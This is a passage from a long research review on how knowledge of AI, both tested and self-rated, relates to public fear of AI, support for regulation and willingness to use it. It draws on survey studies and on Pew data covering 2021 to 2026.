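The quiz coefficient can be used to estimate what the public would think if everyone passed. Political scientists developed this method, called an informed-public simulation, to study American voters. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter developed short quizzes to measure political knowledge and used the results to estimate informed opinion. Bartels (1996) estimated how informed voters would vote in presidential elections in *Uninformed votes*, using interviewers' ratings of how informed people were. Althaus (1998) simulated informed opinions on policy questions from 1988 and 1992 national surveys in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*.

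The method has four steps, which Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, sets out:

1. Ask a representative sample for their opinions, for traits such as age, income and religion, and for answers to a factual quiz.
2. Find the equation that best predicts each opinion from the quiz score and the other traits.
3. Change everyone's quiz score to the maximum, leave their other traits alone, and use the equation to predict their opinions again.
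4. Average the new predictions and compare them with the opinions that people actually gave.

The simulation is meant to preserve the public's make-up. Reporting only the opinions of people who got everything right would be simpler, but they are richer and better educated than the public as a whole. The simulation's prediction for a poor woman in a rural area depends on how informed and uninformed people with her background differ, so it still reflects any interests that go with that background.

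The changes are usually modest. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that in Althaus's later work the average shift across policy questions was 6.5 percentage points, which was often enough to change which side had the most support. Bartels found that incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, although the same candidate would have won each of the six elections. Ahlstrom-Vij also applied the method to a British survey about the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and support for remaining rose from 49.4% to 54.5%.

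For AI regulation, the calculation is short. People who already passed the quiz keep their predicted score, and the 77% who failed each gain 0.257 points:

average change = 0.77 × 0.257 ≈ 0.20

On this estimate, a better informed public would support regulation only slightly more than the present public does, with average support rising from 5.28 to about 5.48. Allowing for sampling error in the coefficient, the increase could plausibly be from 0.13 to 0.27. For comparison, the gap between India and China is 0.82.

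The second regression can be used to estimate roughly how public opinion would shift if everyone passed the quiz. If between 60% and 80% of the people who fail currently agree that AI requires regulation, the share of the whole public that agrees would rise by about 5 to 9 points, which is similar to the average shift in Althaus's work. This estimate and the fifth of a point on the seven-point scale both describe a small difference between people who pass and people who fail, although the estimate in percentage points sounds larger.

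The choice of controls affects any such estimate. Ahlstrom-Vij argues for controlling for people's backgrounds but not their attitudes, to avoid controlling for too much. In the referendum example, the simulated gain for remaining was 6.3 points when the equation left out party identity and union membership, 5.1 when it included them, and 2.5 when it also included a measure of authoritarian views. Lundgren and Tallberg's equation includes ideology and trust as well as perceived risk, so the estimate of 0.20 excludes any effect knowledge has through those attitudes. The equation also assumes that passing the quiz makes the same difference in every country and social group.

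### The causal assumption

The simulation assumes that people who failed the quiz would, if they became informed, answer like people with the same measured traits who passed. This requires knowledge to cause the whole 0.257.

That is doubtful here. Following the news closely could be a confounder, because it teaches people what Anthropic is and why politicians want to regulate AI. Some people may also have learned about AI because they already wanted it regulated. The regression doesn't control directly for either, and both would make the effect look larger than it is. But a quiz this short puts many well-informed people in the low group, which makes the effect look smaller. On balance, the real effect is probably below 0.20, though we can't tell from the survey how far below.

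The quiz also has to indicate wider knowledge of AI, since learning that Anthropic develops AI is unlikely to change someone's mind about regulation. Ahlstrom-Vij defends using quizzes about politics in this way. Delli Carpini and Keeter found that scores on even five questions tracked interviewers' judgments of how informed people were, and people who know about one part of politics tend to know about others. Lundgren and Tallberg report no comparable test of their three questions.

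General knowledge may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) used surveys and randomised experiments to study the effect of knowing specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the US budget goes to foreign aid. Knowing these facts changed people's political views in ways that measures of general knowledge didn't capture. For AI regulation, the most relevant facts are probably about the rules that already exist, which the quiz doesn't cover. People might want new rules more if they learned that their country had no general law on AI, and less if they learned that it already had strict rules.

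Following the same people over time is a better way to test the assumption, which often fails for American voters. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon matched voters who were alike at the start of a campaign and compared those who became better informed with those who didn't. In the United States, the two groups intended to vote differently in September, but the difference had disappeared by election day. In Mexico, it remained. Sekhon suggests that American campaigns give uninformed people enough cues to vote as informed people do. Few voters have been through a campaign fought over AI regulation, so the Mexican result may be the better guide to opinion on it, but nobody has repeated the test for AI.

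Even a perfect estimate of how knowledge affects one person's views wouldn't necessarily hold if everyone were informed. Sekhon points out that if all voters were well informed, politicians, journalists and parties would behave differently too, and survey data can't show how. Likewise, if everyone understood AI, governments might already have passed the rules that informed people want, and people would then have less reason to ask for more.

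## Tested knowledge, self-rated knowledge and perceived risk

People can want AI regulated without thinking it dangerous, so quiz scores that predict support for regulation may not predict fear. Studies that measure perceived risk directly have found opposite relationships with knowledge. Said, Potinteu and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence perspective*, found that people who knew more about AI saw less risk in it, even though the study balanced risks and benefits, whereas Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of ChatGPT*, found that people who knew more about the chatbot saw more risk.

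*Psychological determinants of risk perception about Artificial Intelligence*, from the German institute IWM, suggests that people who know little about AI feel uncertain, which may make them more cautious. Knowledge can also affect perceived risk through trust. Brauner and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars by Robinson-Tay and Peng, in which people who knew more about the cars trusted them more, and those who trusted them saw less risk.

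Lee and colleagues also found that educated people and people interested in politics saw more risk in AI. Brauner and colleagues think this may reflect a critical mindset, which is the opposite of what the deficit model assumes about worried people. It could also reflect news coverage. Sanguinetti and Palomo found that newspaper headlines about AI became more negative after ChatGPT's launch, so people who learned about ChatGPT from newspapers probably learned about its dangers at the same time.

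The studies may also disagree because "knowledge" can mean what people know or what they think they know. Said and colleagues studied both people's knowledge and their confidence in it, which do not always match.

### Knowing and feeling sure

To compare knowledge with confidence, researchers can ask factual questions and have people say after each one how sure they are of their answer. Here are three invented people who took the same ten-question quiz about AI:

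| | Correct answers | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 of 10 | 60% | 70% | 45% |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Carla | 6 of 10 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

All three have the same tested knowledge. Ben is overconfident by 30 percentage points, while Ana and Carla are about as sure as they should be overall. But only Ana has a good sense of which of her answers are right. If researchers simply asked them in a survey, "How much do you know about AI?", Ben would probably rate himself highest, and the researchers would count him as the best informed.

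Real people make Ben's mistake. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people how well they knew various financial concepts, some of them invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented ones, regardless of how much they actually knew. The same was true within other subjects, such as biology.

There is some evidence that a high self-rating for AI literacy, too, is partly a sign of confidence. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes two studies in which people solved reasoning problems with an AI system's help. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher were more confident about how well they had done, but judged it less accurately. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports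 that users thought they had got about 17 of 20 problems right, when they had got about 13. These studies didn't cover AI's dangers.

### Two measures in one survey

A survey in Taiwan provides the cleanest comparison because it measured both tested and self-rated knowledge in the same people. Wen and Chen (2024), in *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, surveyed 502 people in February 2020, excluding anyone with formal education in AI or a job in the field. Respondents rated how much they knew about AI on a scale of 1 to 5, then took a test worth 16 points. Perceived risk was their average agreement, on a scale of 1 to 5, with three statements, including "AI will threaten human society".

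Wen and Chen put both measures of knowledge into the same regression, along with age, sex, education, income, science news, politics and several other traits. The coefficients appear to be in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that pass the usual 5% test:

| | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated knowledge | −0.14* | 0.06 | −0.08 |
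| Test score | 0.09 | 0.18* | 0.18* |

In this survey, people who rated their own knowledge of AI higher saw less risk, while those who scored higher on the knowledge test saw slightly more, although the second estimate could be due to chance. The two coefficients differ by 0.23, and a rough calculation suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The relationship between knowledge and perceived risk in this survey therefore depends on how knowledge is measured.

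Because the equation includes both measures, the −0.14 compares people who have the same test score but rate their knowledge differently. The coefficient is therefore closer to an effect of confidence than of knowledge. It is also small. Someone whose self-rating is one standard deviation higher scores about 0.11 points lower on the five-point risk scale (0.14 × 0.77, where 0.77 is the standard deviation of perceived risk).

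People who scored high on Wen and Chen's test saw more benefit in AI and no less risk, and they supported regulation more. Experts in Pew's survey were similarly hopeful about AI but worried that the government would regulate it too little. In the seven-country quiz, people who passed also supported regulation more. Wen and Chen would have found no clear link between knowledge and support for regulation if they had relied on self-ratings alone.

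However, the test partly measures how powerful people think AI is. It asked what AI can do at present, and people lost a point if they said it could "take over the world" or control their minds. People who are frightened of AI are more likely to choose those answers, which lowers their scores. Other items have the opposite effect, since people gained a point for saying that AI can replace human jobs or run surveillance. It's hard to say whether the net effect is to make high scorers look more worried or less.

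The average score on the 16 true-or-false items was 8.39, and random guessing would give an average of 8. Guessing may have hidden a real relationship, as it may have in Horowitz and colleagues' quiz. The risk scale is also imperfect, because one of its three statements is that AI will change humans' standards of living, which an optimist could agree with.

The sample was also unusually educated, with 79% holding a degree. The survey took place in 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and few people outside the field had then used a system that could write an essay. Respondents who felt they knew about AI may have been thinking of spam filters and search suggestions, which more than half of the sample had used.

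### Self-rated knowledge and 16 worries

A more recent American study found no link between self-rated knowledge and concern. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes the survey, for which Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning, recruited 403 people in October 2025. Participants rated their knowledge of AI, then rated their concern about 16 possible problems from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The problems included low-quality AI content, job losses, scams, autonomous weapons, superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems themselves.

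The study measured overall concern by averaging each person's 16 answers. This is reasonable because people who worried about one problem tended to worry about the rest, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of answers. The correlation between overall concern and self-rated knowledge was −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The study also tested whether concern was highest or lowest among people with middling knowledge and found no sign of either.

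*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., lists the eight most worrying problems individually, including misinformation, job losses and loss of control to AI. Self-rated knowledge had no notable correlation (above 0.15 in either direction) with worry about any of them. The average therefore doesn't seem to hide a large effect in which knowledge makes people more worried about some problems and less worried about others.

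Little else predicted concern either. Self-rated knowledge and 11 other traits, including age, sex, education, income, politics and religiosity, together explained 8% of the differences in concern between people. Even this overstates their influence, since 12 traits unrelated to concern would be expected to explain about 3% by chance in a sample this size. Only being a woman and being spiritual had noticeable effects, both slight.

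This result doesn't clearly conflict with the one from Taiwan. With 403 people, a measured correlation of −0.06 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.04, a range that includes Taiwan's −0.14. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the American survey had no test scores to hold constant, but this probably makes little difference. If self-ratings and test scores had a correlation of 0.3 in Taiwan, leaving out the test would have changed the coefficient for self-rated knowledge from −0.14 to about −0.11 (−0.14 + 0.3 × 0.09). Both surveys are consistent with a weak tendency for people who feel knowledgeable to worry less.

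The American study provides little evidence about experts, because only 10 of its 403 online participants described themselves as experts. Four of those 10 chose "world class", though one would expect no experts of that level in such a sample. All participants also read a definition of each problem before answering questions about it, and half read a longer description with examples, which may have narrowed the differences in what they knew.

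### Familiarity with generative AI

Familiarity differs from both tested and self-rated knowledge, since people can be used to a technology without knowing how it works or claiming to. In *Between AI fear and digital agency*, Barisione, Rama and Marolla (2025) studied familiarity in an online experiment with 1,800 people. They focused on the danger that generative AI will blur the line between real and synthetic content, spread misinformation and undermine democracy.

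People who used social media more and were more comfortable with technology saw less risk. Those unfamiliar with generative AI had more of what the researchers call "epistemic fear", a fear about what AI will do to people's ability to know what is true. Priming participants with political content involving generative AI made them more sensitive to the risks, particularly those less familiar with AI.

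The experiment is good evidence that political content can raise perceived risk, but not that familiarity lowers it, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign familiarity with AI. People who dislike the idea of AI may have avoided it. The stronger reaction among unfamiliar people still fits the idea that their views were less settled.

Barisione and colleagues do not assume that the calmer group is better informed. They suggest that people who are good with technology may underestimate the threat because they are overconfident, while people with little experience may overestimate it. This is plausible, since someone who can usually spot a fake image may forget that most voters can't, or that next year's fakes will be better. But researchers can't show that either group is wrong without knowing how large the risk is, and nobody knows how large the risk from AI is to democracy.

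### The confidence gap

A study of genetically modified food is a major source of the idea that strong opinions about a technology can come from false confidence. Fernbach and colleagues (2019) gave a representative sample of American adults questions about science and genetics and asked them to rate their understanding of genetically modified food. The more strongly people opposed it, the worse they did on the questions and the better they thought they understood the subject. Among most people, those who thought they knew more scored higher, but among the strongest opponents they scored lower. The researchers found a similar pattern in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

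Later work on science in general points the same way. *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023) reports on a study by Cristina Mendonça and colleagues, who used four large surveys from Europe and the United States. They measured overconfidence without asking people to rate themselves, by comparing how often people gave a wrong answer with how often they chose "don't know". If two people each get six questions out of ten right, the one who answers the other four wrongly is more overconfident than the one who chooses "don't know" for them. Overconfidence was greatest among people with a middling amount of knowledge, who also had the least favourable attitudes to science.

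The people with the most misplaced confidence in their knowledge were the fiercest opponents of genetically modified food. None of the studies of AI shows the same pattern, and the Taiwanese results suggest that it may even run the other way, so that in Taiwan such people would be among the least worried about AI. Wen and Chen's equation predicts that someone whose self-rating is one standard deviation above average and whose test score is one below will see 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.23 standard deviations less risk than average. For someone whose self-rating is one below and whose test score is one above, it predicts 0.23 more.

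Wen and Chen attribute their result to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at something to overrate themselves because they can't see their own mistakes. They argue that overconfident people may underestimate AI's risks. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't compare each person's self-rating with that person's test score. Their equation also fits only straight-line relationships, so it would miss a small group of strong opponents who are confident but badly informed, like the one Fernbach and colleagues found.

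Confidence might go with calm about AI but hostility to genetic modification for a simpler reason. People who feel they know about AI often feel that way because they use and enjoy technology. Hardly anyone becomes familiar with genetic modification by using it, so those who feel well informed may have read a lot about it, often from its opponents. If that is right, confident critics of AI should become more common as more people get their ideas about it from campaigns.

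Researchers could look for a confidence gap in existing data. Pew's 2022 quiz and the seven-country quiz both let people say they didn't know, so it would be easy to compare those people with the ones who answered wrongly.

### Which risk people have in mind

The way awareness of risk is measured can also change the direction of the result. In *Rethinking AI literacy education in higher education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested 139 students with explicit questions about AI's risks and with realistic scenarios. Students specialising in AI-related subjects showed more awareness than other students on the explicit questions, but recognised fewer risks in the scenarios. They were also more willing to adopt AI.

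What AI is used for also matters. *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* cites a study by Roy in which doctors who knew more about AI considered it less risky for diagnosing diabetes. Those doctors were judging a tool with a clear purpose, and a doctor can be comfortable with such a tool while fearing AI's effect on elections.

People also distinguish the risk to themselves from the risk to others. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and 2.4% were more concerned about the effects on their own lives. Knowledge might well reduce one worry and not the other. For example, a woman who has read about voice-cloning scams may feel sure she would recognise one but worry more about her father.

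### Results by type of measure

The first three rows cover knowledge, the next two cover self-ratings, and the last two cover familiarity and training:

| Measure | Study | Perceived risk among people who rank higher |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI, with confidence studied separately | Said and colleagues | Lower |
| Score on a 16-point test | Wen and Chen | Slightly higher, but possibly by chance |
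| Knowledge of ChatGPT | Lee and colleagues | Higher |
| Self-rated knowledge | Wen and Chen | Lower |
| Self-rated knowledge | Travis M. | No clear difference |
| Familiarity with technology and generative AI | Barisione and colleagues | Lower |
| AI-related degree subject | Yu and colleagues | Higher in explicit questions, lower in scenarios |

How studies measure knowledge explains some of their disagreement. In these studies, people who feel knowledgeable about AI or comfortable with it worry slightly less than others or about as much. The exception, outside these studies, is Field's survey of experts, where those who said they knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more concerned, but that is knowledge of the arguments for worrying.

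It can't be the whole explanation, because the results for actual knowledge conflict. Said and colleagues found less perceived risk among people who knew more, and Tully and colleagues found less fear among people with higher AI literacy, while the test in Taiwan suggests a slight relationship in the opposite direction. What people know probably matters more here than how much they know, but a quiz gives the same credit for a reassuring fact about AI as for an alarming one.

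## Why people who know less about AI can fear it more and still want it more

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that Americans who did badly on a test of AI knowledge feared AI's impact on humanity more than high scorers did, but were also more willing to use it. The paper is mainly about willingness to use AI, but the evidence for that finding is weaker than the title suggests.

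The three marketing researchers found the result by accident. As Longoni explains in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), reviewers of another paper had asked them to check whether AI literacy affected their findings. They couldn't find a suitable test of general AI knowledge, so they wrote one. When low scorers wanted AI more, the researchers assumed something had gone wrong and repeated the study several times.

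### Two tests of AI literacy

The first test has 25 questions, which the researchers narrowed from 47 with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. Some are technical, such as which language people use to program a robot (Python, not HTML). Others are closer to general computing or privacy, such as where "the cloud" stores data (at a large server farm) and who may not see a patient's records under American health privacy law (the patient's employer). The average score was 13 in a sample chosen to resemble the US population, compared with the 7 or 8 that random guessing would give.

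Claude and ChatGPT wrote the second test, which has 17 questions, one for each skill in a published framework of AI literacy. One question asks which of four things does not use AI: self-driving cars, Google's search algorithm, chatbots or a basic calculator. Another asks which future use of AI is unlikely, and the correct answer is time travel.

These tests cover the workings of AI far better than the seven-country quiz did, but a few answers, like some in the Taiwanese test, depend on people's opinions of AI. In the second test, people lose a point if they say AI typically excels at creativity or emotional understanding instead of pattern recognition. Someone who thinks AI is creative will probably also be keener to have it write a poem, so these questions themselves create part of the link between low scores and receptivity. They can't explain all of it, because Tully and colleagues also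 scored the technical questions separately and still found that low scorers were more receptive.

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. Of 301 online participants, 64% predicted this, and only 17% predicted the opposite. Smaller polls of social media users and business students gave similar results. When researchers asked 36 executives at a large European insurer, all said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI. Longoni says AI chatbots made the same wrong prediction.

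### Low scores and willingness to use AI

Five surveys found the same negative link. The correlations below follow from the test statistics that Tully and colleagues published:

| Sample | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Would use a chatbot for written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool (1 to 5) | −0.09 | −0.28 |
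| 1,006 Americans, representative sample | Prefer AI or a human for five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | Agree with four positive statements about AI products and companies (1 to 7) | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Prefer AI or a human for 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 | −0.19 |

The undergraduates considered four assignments, including a report on the start of the First World War and a poem about falling in love in Venice. Their options ranged from not using the chatbot at all to handing in its text unchanged. A student with ten more correct answers scored about half a point lower on this scale. This may be because good students know more about everything, including AI, and prefer to write their own essays. The study didn't measure the students' grades, but the survey of 401 online workers included a 20-question test of history, biology, geography and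 literature. General knowledge and AI literacy were closely related (0.51), and controlling for general knowledge left the link between AI literacy and AI use intact.

Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries. They measured literacy with Tortoise Media's index of AI "talent", which combines AI jobs, courses and programming activity, and receptivity with a 2021 Ipsos poll. Doubling a country's talent score was associated with a drop of about 6 percentage points in agreement with positive statements about AI products, such as that they are beneficial or trustworthy. The drop was about 4 points after controlling for the country's level of development. This is weak evidence about individuals, because the number of programmers in a country is a poor measure of what everyone else there knows, and the people who welcome AI may not be the ones who know least about it.

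### More fear and more interest

The fear result comes from the survey of 1,000 online participants, which used the 17-question test. Each outcome is on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|
| Receptivity to AI products | −0.04 |
| Fear of AI's impact on humanity | −0.09 |
| Belief that AI is capable | +0.07 |
| AI seems magical | −0.13 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.14 |

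People who answered five more questions correctly scored about 0.45 points lower on fear and 0.2 points lower on receptivity. People who knew less feared AI more and thought it less capable, but wanted it slightly more. When Tully and colleagues controlled for fear and perceived capability, the link between knowing less and being receptive became stronger. This makes sense if fear and doubt reduce the receptivity of people who know less, because comparing people with equal fear and doubt removes that effect.

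The survey measured only some kinds of concern. Its four statements were that AI will make people lose their humanity, turn against them, make them obsolete or stop them connecting with each other. None was about bias or false information, which worried Pew's experts at least as much as the public. High scorers might have been just as worried about those as low scorers.

Averages also can't show that the same people were both afraid and keen, since some low scorers may have been frightened and others enthusiastic. But many people do feel both. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. In another survey, *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, people who used AI were slightly more anxious about it than people who didn't.

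Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor measure of how worried someone is. A translator might use a chatbot every day because her clients expect quick work, yet fear that it will put her out of business. Still, the students in *Rethinking AI literacy education in higher education* who saw more risk in AI were less willing to adopt it. Fear can make a person less keen on AI even if the group that fears it most is also the keenest, because other things about that group, such as how impressive they find AI, may matter more.

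Press coverage often missed this distinction. Tangermann, in *The Tech Industry Has a Dirty Secret*, reported the study under the headline "The More People Learn About AI, the Less They Trust It", though the article mentions that low scorers were more concerned about AI's ethics and its effect on humanity. The headline is also wrong about learning, because none of the studies followed people as they learned. Its claim about trust has a little support, since one of the four statements in the Ipsos poll is about trusting companies that use AI, and agreement with it was lower in countries with more AI talent. A WIRED headline that Longoni lists in her CV, "The less people know about AI, the more they like it", also leaves out the fear.

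### Magic and awe

Tully and colleagues think that AI appeals to people who know little about it because it seems magical. When an AI system tells a good joke, someone who doesn't know how it works may think it must have a sense of humour, a trait she thought only people could have, and feel awe. Someone who knows that the system predicts which words are likely to come next can explain the joke without assuming the system has a sense of humour, and is less impressed. The researchers compare this to learning how a conjuror does a trick.

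They measured magic with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and awe with statements such as "I have goosebumps and gasp". Low scorers agreed more with both. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two things runs through a third. In the representative sample, it works like this:

1. Each extra correct answer makes AI seem 0.09 points less magical.
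2. Among people with the same test score, each extra point of magic goes with some increase in receptivity. The paper doesn't give this number, but about 0.2 would fit its results.
3. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through magic: −0.09 × 0.2 ≈ −0.02.

Tully and colleagues estimate that the part of the link that runs through magic is between −0.03 and −0.01. The whole link is −0.10, so magic accounts for only about 10% to 30% of it. Magic accounts for more of the link in the survey of 1,000 online participants, where the path through magic and then awe was between −0.05 and −0.02, about as large as the whole link of −0.04. But that link was by far the weakest of the five.

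A mediation analysis can show that the data fit an explanation, but not that the explanation is right. The researchers didn't randomly assign who would find AI magical, so they can't rule out two other explanations that would produce the same statistical result. People who already enjoy using AI may call it magical for that reason, and people who tend to agree with any statement will agree that AI is both magical and useful.

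An experiment is a better test, and Tully and colleagues report one in their appendix. They asked 1,032 Americans how likely they would be to use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. Half first read about the "enchanting and magical" world of AI music, and the other half about its "practical and efficient" world. If seeing AI as magical makes people with low AI literacy more willing to use it, the link between low literacy and willingness should have been stronger in the first group. The link was stronger there (−0.12 against −0.06), but a difference that small could easily be chance. The paper calls this "directional evidence", which overstates the result. Still, reading a short paragraph may not have changed how magical AI seemed to anyone.

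*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) provides some independent support for the idea that people can treat AI as mysterious. In the study, 238 people read invented predictions about themselves. Those who believed the predictions attributed to AI also tended to believe those attributed to astrology, and to hold paranormal beliefs. The conclusions don't cover what these people knew about AI, so the study doesn't establish that ignorance of AI causes this pattern.

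### Tasks that reverse the link

If AI seems magical only when it does something human, the link should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. Tully and colleagues tested this with 1,006 members of a consumer panel. They randomly gave each person ten tasks of one kind or the other, and asked whether they would prefer a human or AI to handle each one. The tasks came in matched pairs, such as these:

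| Seems to need human qualities | Does not |
|---|---|
| Writing an opinion piece | Checking a news outlet's facts and sources |
| Inventing a dish that represents a culture | Scaling a recipe up to feed 100 people |
| Counselling dying patients | Analysing medical test results |

Each extra correct answer lowered people's preference for AI by 0.12 points for the human tasks and raised it by 0.08 points for the other tasks. The researchers attribute the reversal to perceived capability. When AI doing a task doesn't seem magical, people decide by how well they think it will do the job, and people who know more about AI generally think it is more capable.

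Tasks were randomly assigned, so the experiment shows that the link depends on the task. It provides less support for magic as the explanation, because the researchers don't report measuring it in this study. Among people who scored one standard deviation above the average, preference for AI was 1.7 points higher for the practical tasks than for the human ones. Among those one standard deviation below, the difference was only 0.6. This could mean that magic makes low scorers too keen on AI counsellors, or that low scorers are worse at telling which tasks suit AI and so answer much the same for everything. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) is closer to the second view, arguing that literacy changes what people use AI for without reducing how much they use it.

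### Careless answers

As with the seven-country quiz, careless answers could produce much of the link between low scores and heavy use. People who click at random do badly on the test, and they would also look like unusually heavy users, because most of the 401 online workers had never used most of the tools in the survey. If only 12 of the 401 answered at random, and knowledge made no difference among the rest, the coefficient would be about −0.06, two-thirds of the one the study found.

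Careless answers can also distort measures of preference. A random answer can be mistaken for enthusiasm for AI when most people would rather have a human, and for reluctance when most would rather have AI. Careless answers might therefore even produce the reversal for practical tasks.

The link was stronger in the sample where more people were careless. In the representative sample, 8% of those who started failed a simple arithmetic question, and the correlation between literacy and receptivity was −0.32. Among the 1,000 online participants, 2% failed a similar question and the correlation was −0.07. Nobody who failed went on to take the survey, but some careless people probably passed, especially in the sample where more people failed. The two surveys also measured receptivity differently, so carelessness may not be the reason for the difference.

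Careless answering is unlikely to explain all of this. In the survey with 26 tasks, Tully and colleagues removed people who failed a check at the end or admitted to answering randomly, and the correlation between knowing about AI and wanting to use it was still −0.19. The fear result is also fairly safe from this problem, since it comes from the sample in which the fewest people failed such a check.

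### After chatbots became familiar

Tully and colleagues submitted their paper in May 2024, and their comparison of countries used a poll taken a year before ChatGPT came out. If AI attracts people because it seems magical, the attraction should fade as they get used to it.

A reanalysis of the survey of 401 online workers suggests that this may be true of chatbots. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, confirmed that low scorers used AI more overall, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds of tool, which included image generators and health apps. About two-thirds of the sample had used a writing assistant in the previous six months, while between 65% and 78% had never used each of the others. The analysis predicts these chances of never having used a tool:

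| | Very low AI literacy | Very high AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | 27% | 35% |
| Other AI tools | 50% | 82% |

"Very low" and "very high" mean two standard deviations below and above the average. The difference for writing assistants could be due to chance, but the difference for other tools could not. The study's evidence is therefore mostly that low scorers reported trying more of the unfamiliar products. This fits the idea that AI seems less magical to people who know more about it, but it also fits careless answering, which would distort the figures most for tools that hardly anyone uses.

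With the original paper's controls, which include how ready people are to adopt new technology, low scorers also used writing assistants significantly more. The difference was not significant when Inouzhe Valdes controlled for age, income, general knowledge, sex and desire for autonomy. Both results can be right, because people who know about AI tend to like technology, which makes them use chatbots more and hides some of the negative link between knowledge and use. So well-informed people may use chatbots about as much as everyone else, but less than people who are equally keen on technology and know less about AI.

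Several newer studies suggest the opposite. Warner (2025) found that students with higher AI literacy used chatbots more, though the sample was only 80 people at one university. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* found that trainee teachers with higher literacy had more positive attitudes. They were also less anxious, which was in turn associated with less negative attitudes. The lower anxiety is consistent with Tully and colleagues' result, but the more positive attitudes are harder to reconcile with it. In the general population, Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* that graduates and people in analytical jobs were more likely than others to use chatbots.

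None of this directly contradicts the original finding. Graduates may know more about AI, but a degree doesn't measure that knowledge. As Tully and colleagues point out, most scales of AI literacy use self-ratings, and *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) found that teachers' self-ratings didn't match their test scores well. People who use chatbots a lot are likely to feel competent with them, so a positive link between self-rated literacy and use is unsurprising.

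All of these studies are correlational, and Tully and colleagues didn't try to teach anyone about AI because they thought it would take too long. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a short tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. Those who took the tutorial reported higher AI literacy than a control group. Trust in AI fell by 0.43 points in the tutorial group and by 0.37 in the control group, perhaps because both groups had learned about AI's limitations. If understanding how AI works puts people off, the effect of one tutorial is too small to detect.

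The claim that low AI literacy makes people more receptive to AI therefore looks doubtful for today's chatbots, and more plausible for products that few people have tried. The finding that people with low literacy fear AI more has had much less scrutiny, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the same test since chatbots became part of everyday life. Longoni's team now offers its test to anyone online, but the website records only the scores, so it can't show whether fear or receptivity changes as people learn more.

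## Heavy users and the rise of concern in the United States, 2021 to 2026

In June 2026, 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Concern rose even though many more people heard about AI and began using it over those years, and people who use AI every day are much less worried than people who never use it.

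The table combines their figures for concern with figures for awareness and use from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*. All of them come from Pew's national surveys:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Heard a lot about AI | Have used ChatGPT | Use any chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | | | |
| 2022 | 38% | 26% | | |
| 2023 | 52% | 33% | 18% | |
| 2024 | 51% | 40% | 23% | 33% |
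| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 34% | |
| 2026 | 52% | 48% | 44% | 49% |

Pew changed the wording of the questions behind the last three columns in 2026. In 2024, for example, it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would say yes to the first question and probably no to the second, so the real growth in use may be larger than 16 points.

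Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after ChatGPT's release. Only 18% of adults had tried ChatGPT by July 2023, so few people can have become worried by using it. If 62% of those users had started out unworried, the same share as among all adults, and all of them had become worried, national concern would have risen by 0.18 × 62 ≈ 11 points, less than the actual 14. Much of the rise probably came from people who had only heard or read about the new chatbots.

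Hearing more about AI doesn't explain the trend well either. From 2023 to 2026, the share of people who had heard a lot rose by another 15 points, and concern didn't move. In the February 2026 survey, people who had heard a lot were also about as pessimistic as people who had heard a little:

| Expected effect of AI over 20 years | Heard a lot | Heard a little |
|---|---|---|
| Bad for society | 39% | 41% |
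| Good for society | 20% | 13% |
| Bad for them personally | 31% | 31% |
| Good for them personally | 29% | 17% |

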